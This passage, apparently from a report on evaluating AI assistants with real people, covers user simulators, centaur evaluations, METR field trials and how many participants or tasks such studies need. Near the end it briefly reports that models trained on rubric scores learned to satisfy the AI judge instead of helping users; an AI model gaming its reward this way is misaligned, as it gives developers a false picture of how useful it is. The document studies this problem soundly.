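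The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave complete information early and adapted without complaint when the agent made a mistake, whereas people objected. This made the agents look more successful than they were with people. The simulators also rated the agents more favorably than people did. A model that trains with such users gets little practice with someone who is vague or annoyed.

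The choice of simulator can also change the result. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users underestimate success on the hardest tasks and overestimate it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were especially poor substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), success rates in the same research varied by up to nine percentage points between simulators. That difference is larger than many of the gains from training.

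In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) judged user simulators by the assistants trained with them. They trained one copy of a small model with a simulator instructed to role-play a user, and another with a simulator fine-tuned on real people's messages. Then 283 people compared the assistants side by side while writing.

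The first assistant's reward rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when it was trained with the role-playing simulator. But people preferred it to the untrained model only 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator 58.1% of the time. A larger role-playing simulator didn't help, but a larger fine-tuned one produced a better assistant on an automated test.

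CollabLLM also trained its model with a simulated user that only played a role, yet people worked faster with the trained model. Role-playing simulators can therefore be useful, perhaps because CollabLLM also rewarded success measured against a reference.

Resemblance to people may not be the best basis for choosing a simulator either. UserLM-8B, fine-tuned on the same collection of real messages, scored only 62.0 on the index from Zhou and colleagues. This doesn't contradict the training experiment, because the index covers customer service and UserLM-8B is smaller than the experiment's fine-tuned simulator. But the two results suggest that developers should judge a simulator by having people test the assistants trained with it.

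### Centaur evaluations

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position*, propose centaur evaluations, which test a person and an AI together and give them a joint score. They argue that this would direct development towards helping people instead of replacing them.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes a version with two budgets, one for computing and one for minutes of human time. Suppose one model helps people reach 70 points in ten minutes and 75 in two hours, while another helps them reach 60 in ten minutes and 90 in two hours. The first is better for a quick summary and the second for an important report, a difference that a test without people would not show.

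The lab acknowledges that such studies take time and money and are harder to reproduce than automated tests. Many machine-learning teams also lack experience designing experiments, and nobody has a trusted simulator that would make trial runs cheap.

Differences between people make the results noisy. Suppose scores vary between participants with a standard deviation of 15 points, and one model is three points better than another. A study with separate groups would need about 390 people per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each person used both models on comparable tasks, and one person's scores varied between tasks with a standard deviation of eight points, the study would need about 110 people in total. But participants might carry habits from one model to the other.

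The result also depends on who takes part. At BCG, weaker consultants gained more from AI than stronger ones, so a model could move up a ranking because the evaluator recruited less skilled people. Evaluators could publish how participants score when they work without AI, but people who refuse to work without it would not take part, as happened in METR's second trial.

These objections are strongest against running a centaur evaluation for every new version of a model. They matter less for an occasional test before release, when a developer needs to know whether months of training have helped the people who use it.

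### One estimate from 246 tasks

A field trial measures the joint outcome more directly than any of the quicker rewards, but it is far too slow for training a model. METR's 2025 trial took months and 246 tasks to produce one estimate, with an interval from a 2% to a 39% slowdown. Even a small training run can need 12,800 separate scores. The estimate also describes the tools as a whole, so it doesn't identify which reply the algorithm should make more likely.

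The width of the interval implies that a typical task took anywhere from about half to nearly twice as long as forecast. With that much variation, a developer would need roughly 4,500 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% difference between two versions of a model. At two hours per task, that is 9,000 hours of work for one comparison.

### Using trials to check cheaper measures

Trials could instead show which easily collected measures are reliable. A developer would record ratings, edits and simulated conversations alongside the joint outcome, then train on whichever measure predicted it best.

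The simulator experiment by Suh and colleagues is a small example. They compared the same assistants on WildBench, a test built from real conversations. AI judges count how many checklist items each reply satisfies. The table shows how often the first assistant in each pair won.

| Comparison | AI judges | People |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-play vs untrained | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs untrained | 68.4% | 58.1% |
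| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs trained with role-play | 63.9% | 57.3% |

The AI judges identified the best assistant but exaggerated every difference. Part of the exaggeration may arise because the participants worked only on writing, while the judges graded many kinds of task. Three assistants are also too few to establish that the test is reliable. The participants reported their preferences, which may not reflect how much time they saved.

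A proper check would need data on many assistants, with one randomly assigned to each person for each task. Comparing tasks done with a single assistant would be misleading, because hard tasks need more editing and more time whatever the assistant does. METR has published the data from both its trials, but each trial compares only working with AI allowed and working with AI forbidden. Giving everyone some assistant, as METR's 2026 pilot did, would also avoid refusals to work without AI.

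Suppose the effects of ten assistants on working time have a standard deviation of 10%. Measuring each effect to within a standard error of 5% would take about 150 tasks per assistant, or 1,500 in all. If the true correlation between a cheap measure and time saved were 0.8, measurement error in the times would reduce the observed correlation to about 0.7. With only ten assistants, the 95% interval for the observed correlation would run from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. Using thirty assistants would narrow the interval to about 0.5 to 0.9 but take 4,500 tasks.

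For each task, the researchers would need the easily collected measures, the hours of everyone involved, an independent grade of the result and a record of later corrections. METR found that self-reported hours aren't enough when people run several agents at once, and it now plans to combine questionnaires with time-use studies, which could supply part of this data. The participants would also have to range from beginners to experts, since a measure may work only for people who can spot mistakes.

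A measure that passes this check can still fail once a developer trains a model on it, as rubric scores did when models learned to satisfy the judge. The developer would therefore have to train a model on the measure and run a new trial comparing it with the previous version. A trial the size of METR's would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall in working time, but would usually miss a 5% fall.
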